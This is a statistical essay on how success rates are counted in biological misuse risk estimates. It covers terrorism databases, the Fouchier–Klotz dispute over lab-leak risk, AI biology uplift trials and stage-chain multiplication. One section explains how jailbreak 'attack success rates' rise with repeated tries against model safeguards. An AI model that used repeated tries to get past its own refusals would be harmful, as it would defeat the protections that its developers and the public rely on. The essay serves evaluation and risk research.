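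The meaning of "success" varies as much as the unit. Righetti compares the following records, among others, to estimate how often a capable attacker would overcome practical obstacles outside the laboratory.

| Unit | What counts as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attempts | Obtaining an agent | 26 of 130 | 20% |
| Biological attempts by individuals | Obtaining an agent | 10 of 48 | 21% |
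| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attempts | Obtaining a weapon or material | 263 of 581 | 45% |
| Terrorists interested in biological weapons | Obtaining an agent | 8 of 14 | 57% |
| Terrorist attacks in Europe | Killing at least one person | about 5,500 of 21,500 | about 25% |
| Plots against US presidents since the Second World War | At least injuring the president | 2 of 32 | 6% |
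| Sophisticated heists | Not failing | 18 of 23 | 78% |

Righetti sensibly treats several of these figures as upper or lower bounds, because averaging them would mix people with plots and acquisitions with deaths.

An attacker who obtains an agent may still have too little of it, be unable to keep it effective or fail to expose anyone. Olvera counts a single fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, which would put the success rate of the database's 130 attempts below 1% if success meant killing someone. Using the 20% as "success per attempt" in the standard product, and then multiplying by the deaths from a completed attack, treats every acquisition as a completed attack.

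Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to produce or spread biological agents, then turned to sarin, a chemical nerve agent. It counts as several failures when the unit is the biological attempt, but when the unit is the group it counts as one failure, or as one success if chemical weapons are included. Suppose a database held ten failed releases by one group and one attempt each by ten other groups, two of which succeeded. The success rate would be 10% per attempt (2 of 20) and 18% per group (2 of 11).

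Ten releases by one group are also not independent. If the material was harmless, all ten were bound to fail. An analyst who assumed an independent 10% chance for each would give the group a 65% chance of at least one success, when the true chance was zero. The opposite mistake is to take the ten failures as strong evidence that such weapons rarely work, when they mainly show that this group's material didn't work.

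### The dispute over laboratory escapes

Terrorist attacks are too rare to settle most arguments about success rates. Laboratory accidents are more common, and in 2014 and 2015 scientists argued in print about how often they happen and showed almost every step of their arithmetic. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* traces the argument to 2011, when Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, announced that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread among mammals.

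Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, estimated how often such a pathogen might infect a laboratory worker and leave the building unnoticed. US records for 2004 to 2010 listed four undetected or unreported infections at laboratories of biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated over those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was about 2 infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. Klotz and Sylvester considered this an underestimate because the 292 included laboratories at levels 2 and 4, but all four infections occurred at level 3.

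Klotz and Sylvester then applied the repeated-attempts formula, treating each laboratory-year as an attempt. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape. For a worst case, they used an official assessment of a planned animal-disease facility, which put the chance of an escape at about 70% over 50 years. They correctly ran the formula backwards to get 2.4% a year, rather than dividing 70% by 50 to get 1.4%. An annual chance of 2.4% implies a 91% chance of at least one escape over 100 laboratory-years.

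An ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes a 2014 estimate by two infectious disease experts, Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, in two units, as a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year. The two figures come from different accident records, so neither is a conversion of the other. This is why the figure per worker is higher, even though a laboratory with several workers cannot pose less risk than one of them.

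In a January 2015 reply to Klotz and Sylvester, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier started from the same US records they had used but counted people. About 10,000 people a year had access to the laboratories, or 70,000 person-years in total. The table shows the remaining steps of his reasoning.

| Step | Divide by | Chance of infection per person-year |
|---|---|---|
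| Four infections in 70,000 person-years | | 1 in 17,500 |
| None involved a virus, so Fouchier assumed fewer than one | 4 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Stricter containment, training and working in pairs | 10 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination of staff, 65% effective | 2.9 | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure, 80% effective | 5 | 1 in 10 million |

Ten people had access to Fouchier's laboratory, so the chance per laboratory-year was 1 in a million. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, made this conversion explicit and compared the result with 2 in 1,000. Comparing 1 in 10 million per person directly with 2 in 1,000 per laboratory gives a 20,000-fold disagreement, which the conversion reduces to 2,000-fold. Laboratories in the US records averaged 34 people with access, against Fouchier's ten, which accounts for a further factor of 3.4. The remaining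 factor of about 570 comes entirely from the four divisions in the table, which concern evidence and safety measures rather than units.

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed all four divisions. They said Fouchier had removed bacterial infections from the numerator but left the people and laboratories that worked with bacteria in the denominator. Even with a proper denominator, zero infections would give a 95% upper limit of three, by the rule of three, rather than one. They called the factor of 10 for stricter containment arbitrary. They also argued that dividing by the benefits of vaccines and drugs counts those benefits twice, because many workers in the original records already had the vaccines and drugs, and the four infections happened anyway.

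This last objection is to double counting, an error that also affects misuse estimates. If the recorded rate already included the full benefit of vaccines and drugs, removing those two divisions would raise Fouchier's figure 14-fold. Using three viral infections instead of one would triple it again. The result would be about 1 in 23,000 per laboratory-year, which is about 43 times Fouchier's figure but still 46 times lower than Klotz's. Most of the remaining gap would come from the size of the laboratory and the factor of 10 for containment. The correction may go somewhat too far, since Lipsitch and Inglesby said only that vaccines and drugs protected workers against many of the pathogens in the records.

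They also objected to counting people at all, because some people with access to a laboratory may hardly ever work in it, and preferred to count hours. Laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three known infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work, or about 1% per 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time year. That is about 165 times the rate of 4 in 70,000 person-years. Working time alone could explain the difference only if the average person with access spent just 12 hours a year in a level 3 laboratory. Unreported infections, riskier work at the institute or chance in a count of three must explain some of it.

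Fouchier then estimated the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. Earlier studies had put this at 5% to 60%. Fouchier divided it by 100 because vaccines and drugs would reduce the amount of virus a worker gave off, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. Multiplying the result by the infection rate gave at most 3 in a trillion per person-year, or one escape with onward spread every 33 billion years for a laboratory of ten. Undark gives the 3 in a trillion as the chance "in a given year" without saying that it is per person, and the chance for the whole laboratory is ten times as high.

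Quarantine can cut onward spread 100-fold only if staff notice nearly every infection. Klotz and Sylvester cite a simulation in which an escape had a 5% to 15% chance of going undetected, in which case quarantine cannot help. If quarantine cut onward spread 100-fold for the infections staff noticed, the overall reduction would be about 17-fold if 5% of infections went unnoticed and about 6-fold if 15% did. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that safeguards inside a laboratory do nothing when someone carries live material out by mistake, as had happened in three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One such mistake can defeat several safeguards at once, so multiplying their separate effects overstates the protection.

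Converting a yearly probability into a waiting time also caused confusion. Fouchier had restated a probability of 1 in a million per year as one infection in a million years. Klotz put a million years into the repeated-attempts formula and found that the chance of at least one infection by then is 63%, rather than 50% or 100%. In a later comment in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015), Klotz solved the formula for time, so that readers can calculate how long it takes to reach any chosen probability. At 1 in a million per year, the chance reaches 50% after 693,000 years. At 2 in 1,000 per year, it reaches 50% after 346 years for one laboratory, but in under 12 years for 30 laboratories.

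Klotz estimated the risk for the whole field rather than one laboratory, assuming 30 laboratories working for ten years. The chance of at least one escape would be 45% if each laboratory's yearly risk were 2 in 1,000, 5.8% at a tenth of that rate, and 0.03% at Fouchier's rate. Klotz considered even 0.03% unacceptable, assuming a 10% chance that an escape would start a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did. This gives 4,200 expected deaths over the ten years, or 14 per laboratory per year.

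Fouchier, in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, said that just over a handful of laboratories did this work, all with rigorous safety practices, and rejected the 10% and the 140 million. He also complained that Klotz had assumed a million years of experiments, though Klotz had used that number only to interpret Fouchier's waiting time. Fouchier partly conceded the main point, agreeing that the factor of 10 for containment was an assumption that needed further analysis and that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were doing such research as of 2017. The number of laboratories was a minor part of the disagreement, since 14 laboratories would have a 24% chance of an escape in ten years at Klotz's rate and a 0.014% chance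 at Fouchier's.

Undark reports that in a 2016 study for the US government, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated that US influenza and coronavirus laboratories would together have one accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, with a 1 in 250 chance that it would lead to a pandemic. That implies one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years, but this figure covers all those laboratories, so it cannot be compared directly with a figure for a single laboratory. Gryphon questioned whether anyone could estimate absolute risk accurately, because data on human error were sparse and the United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents. Klotz disagreed and continued to publish estimates.

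### Success rates in red-team tests

AI developers and researchers use red-team tests to find out how easily people can get a model to do something it should refuse. They usually summarize the results as an "attack success rate". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that many comparisons of these rates are unsound because the rates measure different things. The rate is normally the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, as its name suggests. A goal is one harmful request in a test set, and studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal.

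One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The researchers tried each request 392 times with the new method, used a scoring program to pick the most promising response, and counted the request as a success if that response qualified. For the older method, they judged a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries, so readers cannot tell from these rates which method is better.

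Chouldechova and colleagues also ran an experiment that demonstrates the formula's main weakness. They tested 100 requests under 49 settings of a model, with 49 tries per request under each setting. The average success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except under the most extreme settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's responses more varied. If every request had had the same 20% chance on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once under any setting. The share rose because more requests went from virtually no chance of success to a small chance per try, which adds up over 49 tries.

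A fair comparison gives each method the same number of tries. With 50 tries each, 83% of unmodified requests succeeded against one model. Another study reported 88% for the best specialised method against the same model, also with about 50 tries, and below 60% for most of the other methods. The studies used different judges of success, so the 83% and 88% figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of specialised methods may come from repetition.

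Differences in judging can create a gap in measured rates even when the number of tries is the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give a harmful response half the time, and an automated judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one model and missed harmful responses on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The test requests may also be poor examples of harm. In one set of ten requests about political activities, the researchers found only one where complying would clearly break the developer's rules.

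A misuse estimate should use the number of tries that real attackers would make. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the chance of success per try from 1% to 0.1%, and tries are independent. Someone who tries once becomes a tenth as likely to succeed. For someone who tries 392 times, the chance of succeeding at least once falls from 98% to 32%, and for someone who tries 5,000 times it stays above 99%.

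## What uplift trials measure

Red-team tests show what a model will produce, while uplift trials test what people can do with that output by giving them the same tasks with and without AI. Two biology trials published in February 2026 measured different things. One counted the people who finished a laboratory project, and found that novices with AI were no more likely to finish than novices who had only the internet. The other scored answers, and found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. Only the first result resembles the chance of success that a misuse estimate requires.

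### People who finish and answers that are right

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the first trial, which Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks they worked individually on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got no technical instruction and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95%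 interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the second trial, from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In it, 57 biology novices worked on difficult computer-based tasks. Ten of them, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one coding task, with or without AI.

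| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | laboratory tasks | questions and coding on a computer |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | up to 13 hours per task |
| What the headline result counts | people who completed all three core tasks | right answers |
| Without AI | 6.6% of people | about 5% of answers |
| With AI | 5.2% of people | over 17% of answers |
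| Headline ratio | 0.79 | 4.16 |

The second trial's ratio does not carry over to the first trial, even though their starting points were similar (5% and 6.6%). Multiplying 6.6% by 4.16 gives 27%, or about 21 of the 77 people with AI, whereas only four finished.

Even for answers, 4.16 overstates the change. Accuracy rose from 5% for novices without AI to 17% for those with it, a factor of 3.4. The figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues call the range from 2.63 to 6.87 an odds-ratio interval, and an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise 5% to 18%, which fits their "over 17%". The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) nevertheless repeats that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate.

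How a gain in accuracy affects a person's chance of success depends on how many right answers they need and how many tries they get. The table below assumes that tries are independent and that people can recognise a right answer when they find one.

| What a person needs | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer in one try | 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| One right answer in 20 tries | 64% | 98% | 1.5 |
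| Three right answers in three tries | 0.0125% | 0.58% | 47 |

The same gain in accuracy can thus raise a person's chance of success by half or multiply it by 47. Differences between people add to the uncertainty, since an average accuracy of 18% could mean that everyone gets about one question in six right or that a few people get most questions right. Zhang and colleagues did not set a pass mark that would show how many people could do a whole job.

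The measured uplift also depends on whether the unit is a question or a statement within it. In the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the eight tests in the trial, each question asks for all the true statements in a list. Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, a ratio of 5.4. Suppose every list had five statements, an answer counted only if all five were right, and people judged each statement independently. They would then have judged 55% of statements correctly without AI and 77% with it, a ratio of 1.4. Tossing a coin for each statement would get 50% of statements and 3% of questions right.

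On this test, novices with AI also outscored experts without it, who scored 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90.

### Task, setting and statistical power

The two trials' results would probably have differed even if both had counted the same thing. Laboratory work takes manual skill that text conveys poorly, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found another obstacle in the participants' conversations with the models, which often gave wrong advice.

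Results also varied between tasks within the Scale AI and SecureBio trial. On the longest task, people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made little difference there because they had given both groups the key scientific paper.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two trials and infers that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is plausible, but the gap between 0.79 and 4.16 is a poor measure of the difference because part of it comes from counting people in one trial and answers in the other.

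When people have unlimited tries, the success rate can also hide an improvement. On a preliminary task in measuring small volumes of liquid, 82% of people with AI eventually met the standard, against 78% without it, a risk ratio of 1.05. But those who succeeded needed a median of five attempts with AI and eight without. In a cell-growing task, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. A misuse estimate would have to count such gains partly as more attempts per year, because people who finish sooner can start again sooner.

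The Active Site result counts 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not finishing. This is right for a randomised comparison, but an analyst who has already removed quitters from the number of attempts would count quitting twice by using the resulting rates. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 6.3% of those with AI finished, as did 7.8% of those without it, and that analyst should start from these higher rates.

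The trial was also too small for the success rates that occurred. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rate without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With two more finishers in the AI group, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The result is evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it cannot distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

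To get more information, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above one. The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence. The unit here is one person's result on one task, after as many attempts as the person chose to make. For completing all three core tasks, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 with the same model, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Neither figure is a ratio of success rates per attempt.

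The upper limit of 2.62 is also close to the other trial's lower limit of 2.63 only by coincidence. One interval is for a risk ratio among people and the other is for an odds ratio among answers, so the small gap between them does not mean that the two trials narrowly contradict each other.

### What 400 answers from ten people are worth

The allocation table for the written part of the Scale AI and SecureBio trial implies that ten participants gave about 394 answers, or about 39 per person. Two people answered each of 188 questions, and one person answered each of another 18. Answers from the same person tend to be similar in quality, because someone who reads scientific papers well, or knows how to question a chatbot, has that advantage on every question.

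The design effect used for classrooms in medical trials applies here too, with people in place of classrooms. If there are n answers, m of them per person, and the likeness between answers from the same person is ρ, the equivalent number of independent answers is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 10 people each give 40 answers, and the correlation between answers from the same person (ρ) is 0.1. The effective sample size is then the 400 answers divided by 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.9, or about 82 independent answers. The value of ρ here is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

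| Likeness (ρ) | 400 answers from 10 people | 400 answers from 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.02 | 225 | 339 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 211 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 108 |

Asking the same people more questions soon adds little information. If each of the ten people answered 80 questions instead of 40, the 800 answers would be worth about 90 independent ones. More questions could never raise that number above 100, which is the number of people divided by ρ.

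Results from the same participant do tend to be alike in this kind of data. When Hong and colleagues compared statistical models of the Active Site results, models that gave each participant an individual skill level predicted the results much better than models that did not. This likeness is not a problem for their main outcome, because each person contributes a single result, finished or not finished.

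All ten participants worked both with and without AI, so the figure of 82 is wrong for the effect of AI. It would be right if five people had answered all their questions with AI and the other five without it. A strong participant raises the averages for both conditions by a similar amount, so most of that advantage cancels in the difference between them. If each person answers 20 questions each way, ρ is 0.1, and AI helps everyone equally, the 400 answers are about as informative about the effect as 440 independent ones, because differences in ability no longer add noise.

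AI probably helps some people more than others, though. If the benefit varies between people as much as ability does, the 400 answers provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. The effective sample size for this design is therefore larger than the formula for separate groups gives, but it may be smaller than 400. Asking these ten people more questions would not show whether their gains are typical of novices.

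The alternation had its own weaknesses. Participants switched conditions in a fixed order rather than at random, and what they learned from AI on one question could help them on the next without it, which would make the effect look smaller. Eighteen questions had only one respondent, so their answers with and without AI can't be compared. Different people's answers may also be alike if they copied them from the same model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a third of all messages.

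### Checking the published interval

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their interval from 2.63 to 6.87 allows for repeated answers from the same people. They describe in detail a model with a separate level for each participant, but they used it to analyse the participants' written comments. For the accuracy results, they say only that they adjusted for variability.

If the published interval treats all answers as independent, but 400 answers carry only as much information as 210 independent ones, a rough recalculation widens the interval to about 2.1 to 8.1. With the larger correction, from 400 to 82, it widens to about 1.4 to 12. Both ranges stay above one, so the finding that AI helped novices answer these questions holds under either correction. But if the published interval ignored clustering, the size of the benefit is much less certain than that interval suggests.

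Another figure in the paper has a clearer unit problem. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining risky information despite the models' safeguards. The table behind this figure lists shares of "participants", with a stated sample of 57 people. But one share is 98.5%, and the highest share below 100% that 57 people can produce is 98.2%. Every share in the table matches a whole number out of 77 with AI or out of 68 without it. The unit must be something other than a person, perhaps one person's work on one test, which would make the 89.6% figure 69 cases out of 77.

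In those 69 cases, participants' comments did not mention trouble with safeguards, which is weaker evidence than a statement that they had none. An AI model classified the comments, and it recorded a refusal by an AI model in 22% of the cases without AI, which suggests the classification was unreliable.

### Plans by teams and ratios without units

An earlier study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), used a different unit. It had teams plan a biological attack and scored the viability of each team's plan. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a study of 15 teams, with four to six in each condition, in which the average score with AI was 0.94 times the score without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

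The sample consists of 15 plans, regardless of how many people were on each team or how many judges scored each plan. With five teams in each of two conditions, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about twice as large as the usual spread between teams. RAND reported in its summary that the models available at the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. But the study measured the quality of plans, and the risk of an attack also depends on how many people try and whether they can carry out a plan.

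Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure for all such studies. They argue that because the ratio has no unit, it allows comparisons between studies that measure accuracy, speed or quality. This would make results easier to summarise, and a ratio is more informative than a score with AI alone. But a ratio of two shares of answers still describes answers rather than people, even though it has no unit. Using this measure would make Active Site's 0.79, RAND's 0.94 and an accuracy ratio of about 3.5 from the Scale AI and SecureBio trial look like measurements on the same scale.

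Another weakness of ratios of quality scores is that they depend on where the scale starts. If judges rate plans from 1 to 9 and AI raises the average from 2 to 4, the ratio is 2. If they number the same nine grades from 0 to 8, the average rises from 1 to 3 and the ratio is 3.

When nobody succeeds without AI, the proposed ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues interpret that as a sign that AI has given people a new capability and that the highest level of scrutiny is warranted. In small trials, this interpretation will often be wrong. Two of the earlier studies they list had only eight and ten people per condition. If 6.6% of people can do a task unaided, as in the Active Site trial, there is a 51% chance that nobody in a control group of ten will succeed. Even if AI made no difference, about a quarter of trials with ten people in each group would have no successes without AI and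 at least one with it.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers about their studies, most of which were larger, with a median of 110 participants. One interviewee complained that the model cards in which AI companies publish results often omit basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Without those facts, readers cannot identify the unit behind a ratio. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes the study didn't test.

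### Newer models and more skilled users

Both February trials used models from 2025, which are now far behind the best available. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the Active Site tasks, including correct recommendations where a mid-2025 model had been wrong. This is a good reason not to treat 0.79 as a current estimate. But accuracy is again a measure of answers, and it remains unknown how many more novices would finish the tasks with the better advice.

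Some of the newest company tests involve no human participants, so they measure what a model can do rather than human uplift. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, an average of three each. If results from the same academic are correlated, with ρ = 0.1, the 21 provide about as much information as 17 or 18 independent ones. Running the model ten times on each would produce 210 predictions but still cover only 21 experiments. Another test in the same document measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

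Neither February trial gave AI to biology experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Active Site data offer little support for this. On the cell-growing task, people with more biology experience did not benefit more from AI, and their estimated benefit was slightly smaller. But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so this mostly compared novices with other novices.

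Righetti's model of epidemic terrorism concerns people with science degrees. One of its main scenarios is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of them who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The Active Site result uses the same unit, a share of people, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9. But it comes from novices using mid-2025 models on simpler, harmless tasks, so it doesn't establish how likely that scenario is for graduates using current models.

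## Multiplying the stages of an attack

Few trials cover a whole attack, so analysts often split an attack into stages, such as finishing the laboratory work and then avoiding arrest, and multiply the stages' success rates. This sequence is called a stage chain, or a funnel, because some attackers drop out at every stage. The same data can give very different answers depending on which people each rate includes.

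### The chain rule

For three stages A, B and C, the chain rule of probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

"Given" means that the rate is conditional: it counts only those who passed the earlier stages. In the invented example below, 100 groups start an attack and 10 complete it.

| Stage | Groups that pass | Share of those who reached the stage | Share of all starters |
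|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| Third | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Product | | 10% | 0.8% |

Multiplying the conditional rates gives the correct answer, 10%, while multiplying the shares of all starters gives 0.8%, or less than one group. The 60 groups that failed at the first stage are also missing from the 20 and the 10 that passed later, so multiplying the last column counts their failure three times and failures at the second stage twice.

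This error distorts uplift as well as the baseline. Suppose AI raises the first rate from 40% to 60% and changes nothing else. Then 60, 30 and 15 groups pass the three stages, so the chance of success rises from 10% to 15%, a risk ratio of 1.5. An analyst who multiplies shares of all starters gets a rise from 0.8% to 2.7%, a risk ratio of almost 3.4. The gain in percentage points is too small (1.9 instead of 5) and the ratio is too large. If AI had helped only at the last stage, the ratio would have been correct, because that stage's rate enters the faulty product only once.

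A stage's success rate must also allow for retries. If each try has a 20% chance of success at each of three stages, only 0.8% of people pass all three on the first try, but 30% do if they get five independent tries at each.

### Active Site's task rates

Active Site's laboratory trial shows how far the product of task success rates can be from the actual rate of completing all the tasks. Its three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues report differences and ratios between the two groups for the separate tasks, and these imply the counts below.

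| | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) |
| Product of the three rates | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Completed all three | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The product predicts about one finisher without AI and one or two with AI, but five people finished without AI and four finished with it. It also reverses the comparison, predicting that people with AI would be 1.6 times as likely to finish as people without it, when they were 0.79 times as likely.

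Part of the gap comes from the same error as in the invented example. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the nine people who produced the virus without AI had all passed cell culture. Multiplying their 11.8% share by the 55.3% cell culture rate counts the cell culture failures twice. Leaving out the cell culture rates raises the products to 2.2% without AI and 2.8% with it, still well below the actual shares.

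The rest of the gap arises because the same people tended to succeed at both remaining tasks. Without AI, five of the nine people who produced the virus also completed cloning (56%), compared with nine of the other 67 (13%). With AI, the figures were four of 14 (29%) and eight of 63 (13%). People who left the trial early failed most tasks, which explains only a little of this pattern. Among the 64 people in each group who attended regularly, multiplying the three task success rates still predicts only 1.2 finishers without AI and 1.9 with it.

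Multiplying the conditional rates for the internet group (42 of 76, 9 of 42 and 5 of 9) gives the correct 6.6%. This calculation puts cloning last, although participants could attempt it early. The chain rule works in any order, as long as each rate is calculated only among participants who passed the tasks that come before it in the calculation.

These conditional rates don't establish where AI helped. Of those who passed cell culture, 21% produced the virus without AI and 26% did with it, but the trial can't establish that AI caused this difference. Random assignment made the full groups similar at the start, but not the 42 people who passed cell culture without AI and the 53 who passed with it. The AI group also passed cell culture sooner, which left more time for the next task. Participants chose what to work on, and Active Site released the tasks at different times. Hong and colleagues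 accept that they cannot cleanly separate these influences from the effect of AI on a single task.

The three tasks also do not form a real production chain. The staff supplied the DNA that participants needed for virus production, so nobody had to use the product of their own cloning. The 6.6% and 5.2% are the shares of participants who completed three separate exercises, and the trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

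### One filter in two factors

An analyst who uses correct conditional rates within a chain can still count a failure twice, because two factors with different names can include the same filter.

Righetti multiplies the share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory by the share of those people who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as attention from the police. One guide to the second share is the fraction of terrorist attacks in Europe that kill anyone, which is about 25%. But some of the other 75% failed for technical reasons, which the first share is meant to cover. Righetti notes this and treats the 25% as something of a lower bound.

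Suppose 40 of 100 attackers have the technical skill, and half of those 40 overcome the practical obstacles. A historical record would show 20 successes in 100 attempts. An analyst who takes that 20% as the practical success rate and multiplies it by 40% for skill gets 8%. The correct calculation multiplies 40% by 50%, the practical success rate among skilled attackers, which gives 20%.

It is also easy to count giving up twice. Righetti's laboratory success rate for science graduates, about 1%, already averages over people who stop after a month and people who continue for a year or more, so the model has no separate factor for perseverance. Multiplying the 1% by the 8% of people who would keep going for a year would make the estimate more than 12 times too low. An estimate that uses the 8% needs a success rate for people who work for the full year.

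The number of attempts can already account for arrests. Of Binder's roughly 132 biological events, only 28 were attacks or attempted attacks. An analyst who starts from the 132 needs a factor for plots that the police stopped or the plotters dropped, but the 28 already exclude those plots. Multiplying the 28 by the ratio of 28 to 132, or 21%, would apply that factor twice and leave only six.

### One benefit at every stage

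The same kind of double-counting can exaggerate what AI adds. Suppose a trial of a whole four-stage task finds that AI doubles the share of people who finish, from 1% to 2%. If an analyst then doubles the success rate at each stage, the estimated benefit becomes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or sixteenfold, and the estimated share who finish becomes 16%. Spreading the measured doubling evenly over the four stages would raise each rate by only about 19%.

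Sometimes the result is impossible, which exposes the error. If 10% of people finish without AI, a sixteenfold increase would mean that 160% finish with it. If only 1% finish without AI, the same calculation gives 16%, which looks plausible, so the error can go unnoticed.

A sixteenfold increase would be correct if AI doubled each of the four conditional rates, but a table of how many groups pass each stage can suggest that AI doubled every rate when it doubled only one. If AI doubles only the first rate in the example of 100 groups, then 80, 40 and 20 groups pass instead of 40, 20 and 10. Every number in the table has doubled, and multiplying the three doublings gives an eightfold increase, but the number of groups that complete the attack has only doubled.

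Active Site's data contain a milder version of this problem. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and found that, at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, more people completed the step with AI than without it. This is good evidence that AI helped people get further, but it is much weaker than 21 separate findings would be, because a lead at an early step carries over to later ones.

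Cell culture had an intermediate milestone, so the effect of AI can be split into two stages. The published percentages imply that 49 people reached the milestone without AI and 58 with it, a risk ratio of 1.17. Among those who reached it, 86% without AI and 91% with AI completed the task, a ratio of 1.07. Multiplying these two ratios gives 1.25, which is the ratio for completing the task overall. Multiplying 1.17 by 1.25 gives 1.46, which is too high because the overall ratio already includes the effect on reaching the milestone.

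An analyst could make the same mistake with the trial's pooled risk ratios, which were 1.42 for a typical task and 1.32 for the three-task sequence. Someone who had only the first figure might cube it and get 2.9 for the sequence, above the upper limit of the sequence's interval (2.35). The 1.42 compares shares of all participants, including those who never reached a given task, so it isn't a conditional effect that an analyst can multiply across stages.

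### When the same people pass every stage

The errors above come from counting something more than once. An analyst who avoids them can still underestimate the chance of success by treating the stages as independent.

As a rough check on how often experts would succeed in the laboratory, Righetti considers a procedure with 14 hard steps and a 3% chance of a mistake at each. The calculation is

0.97^14 = 65%

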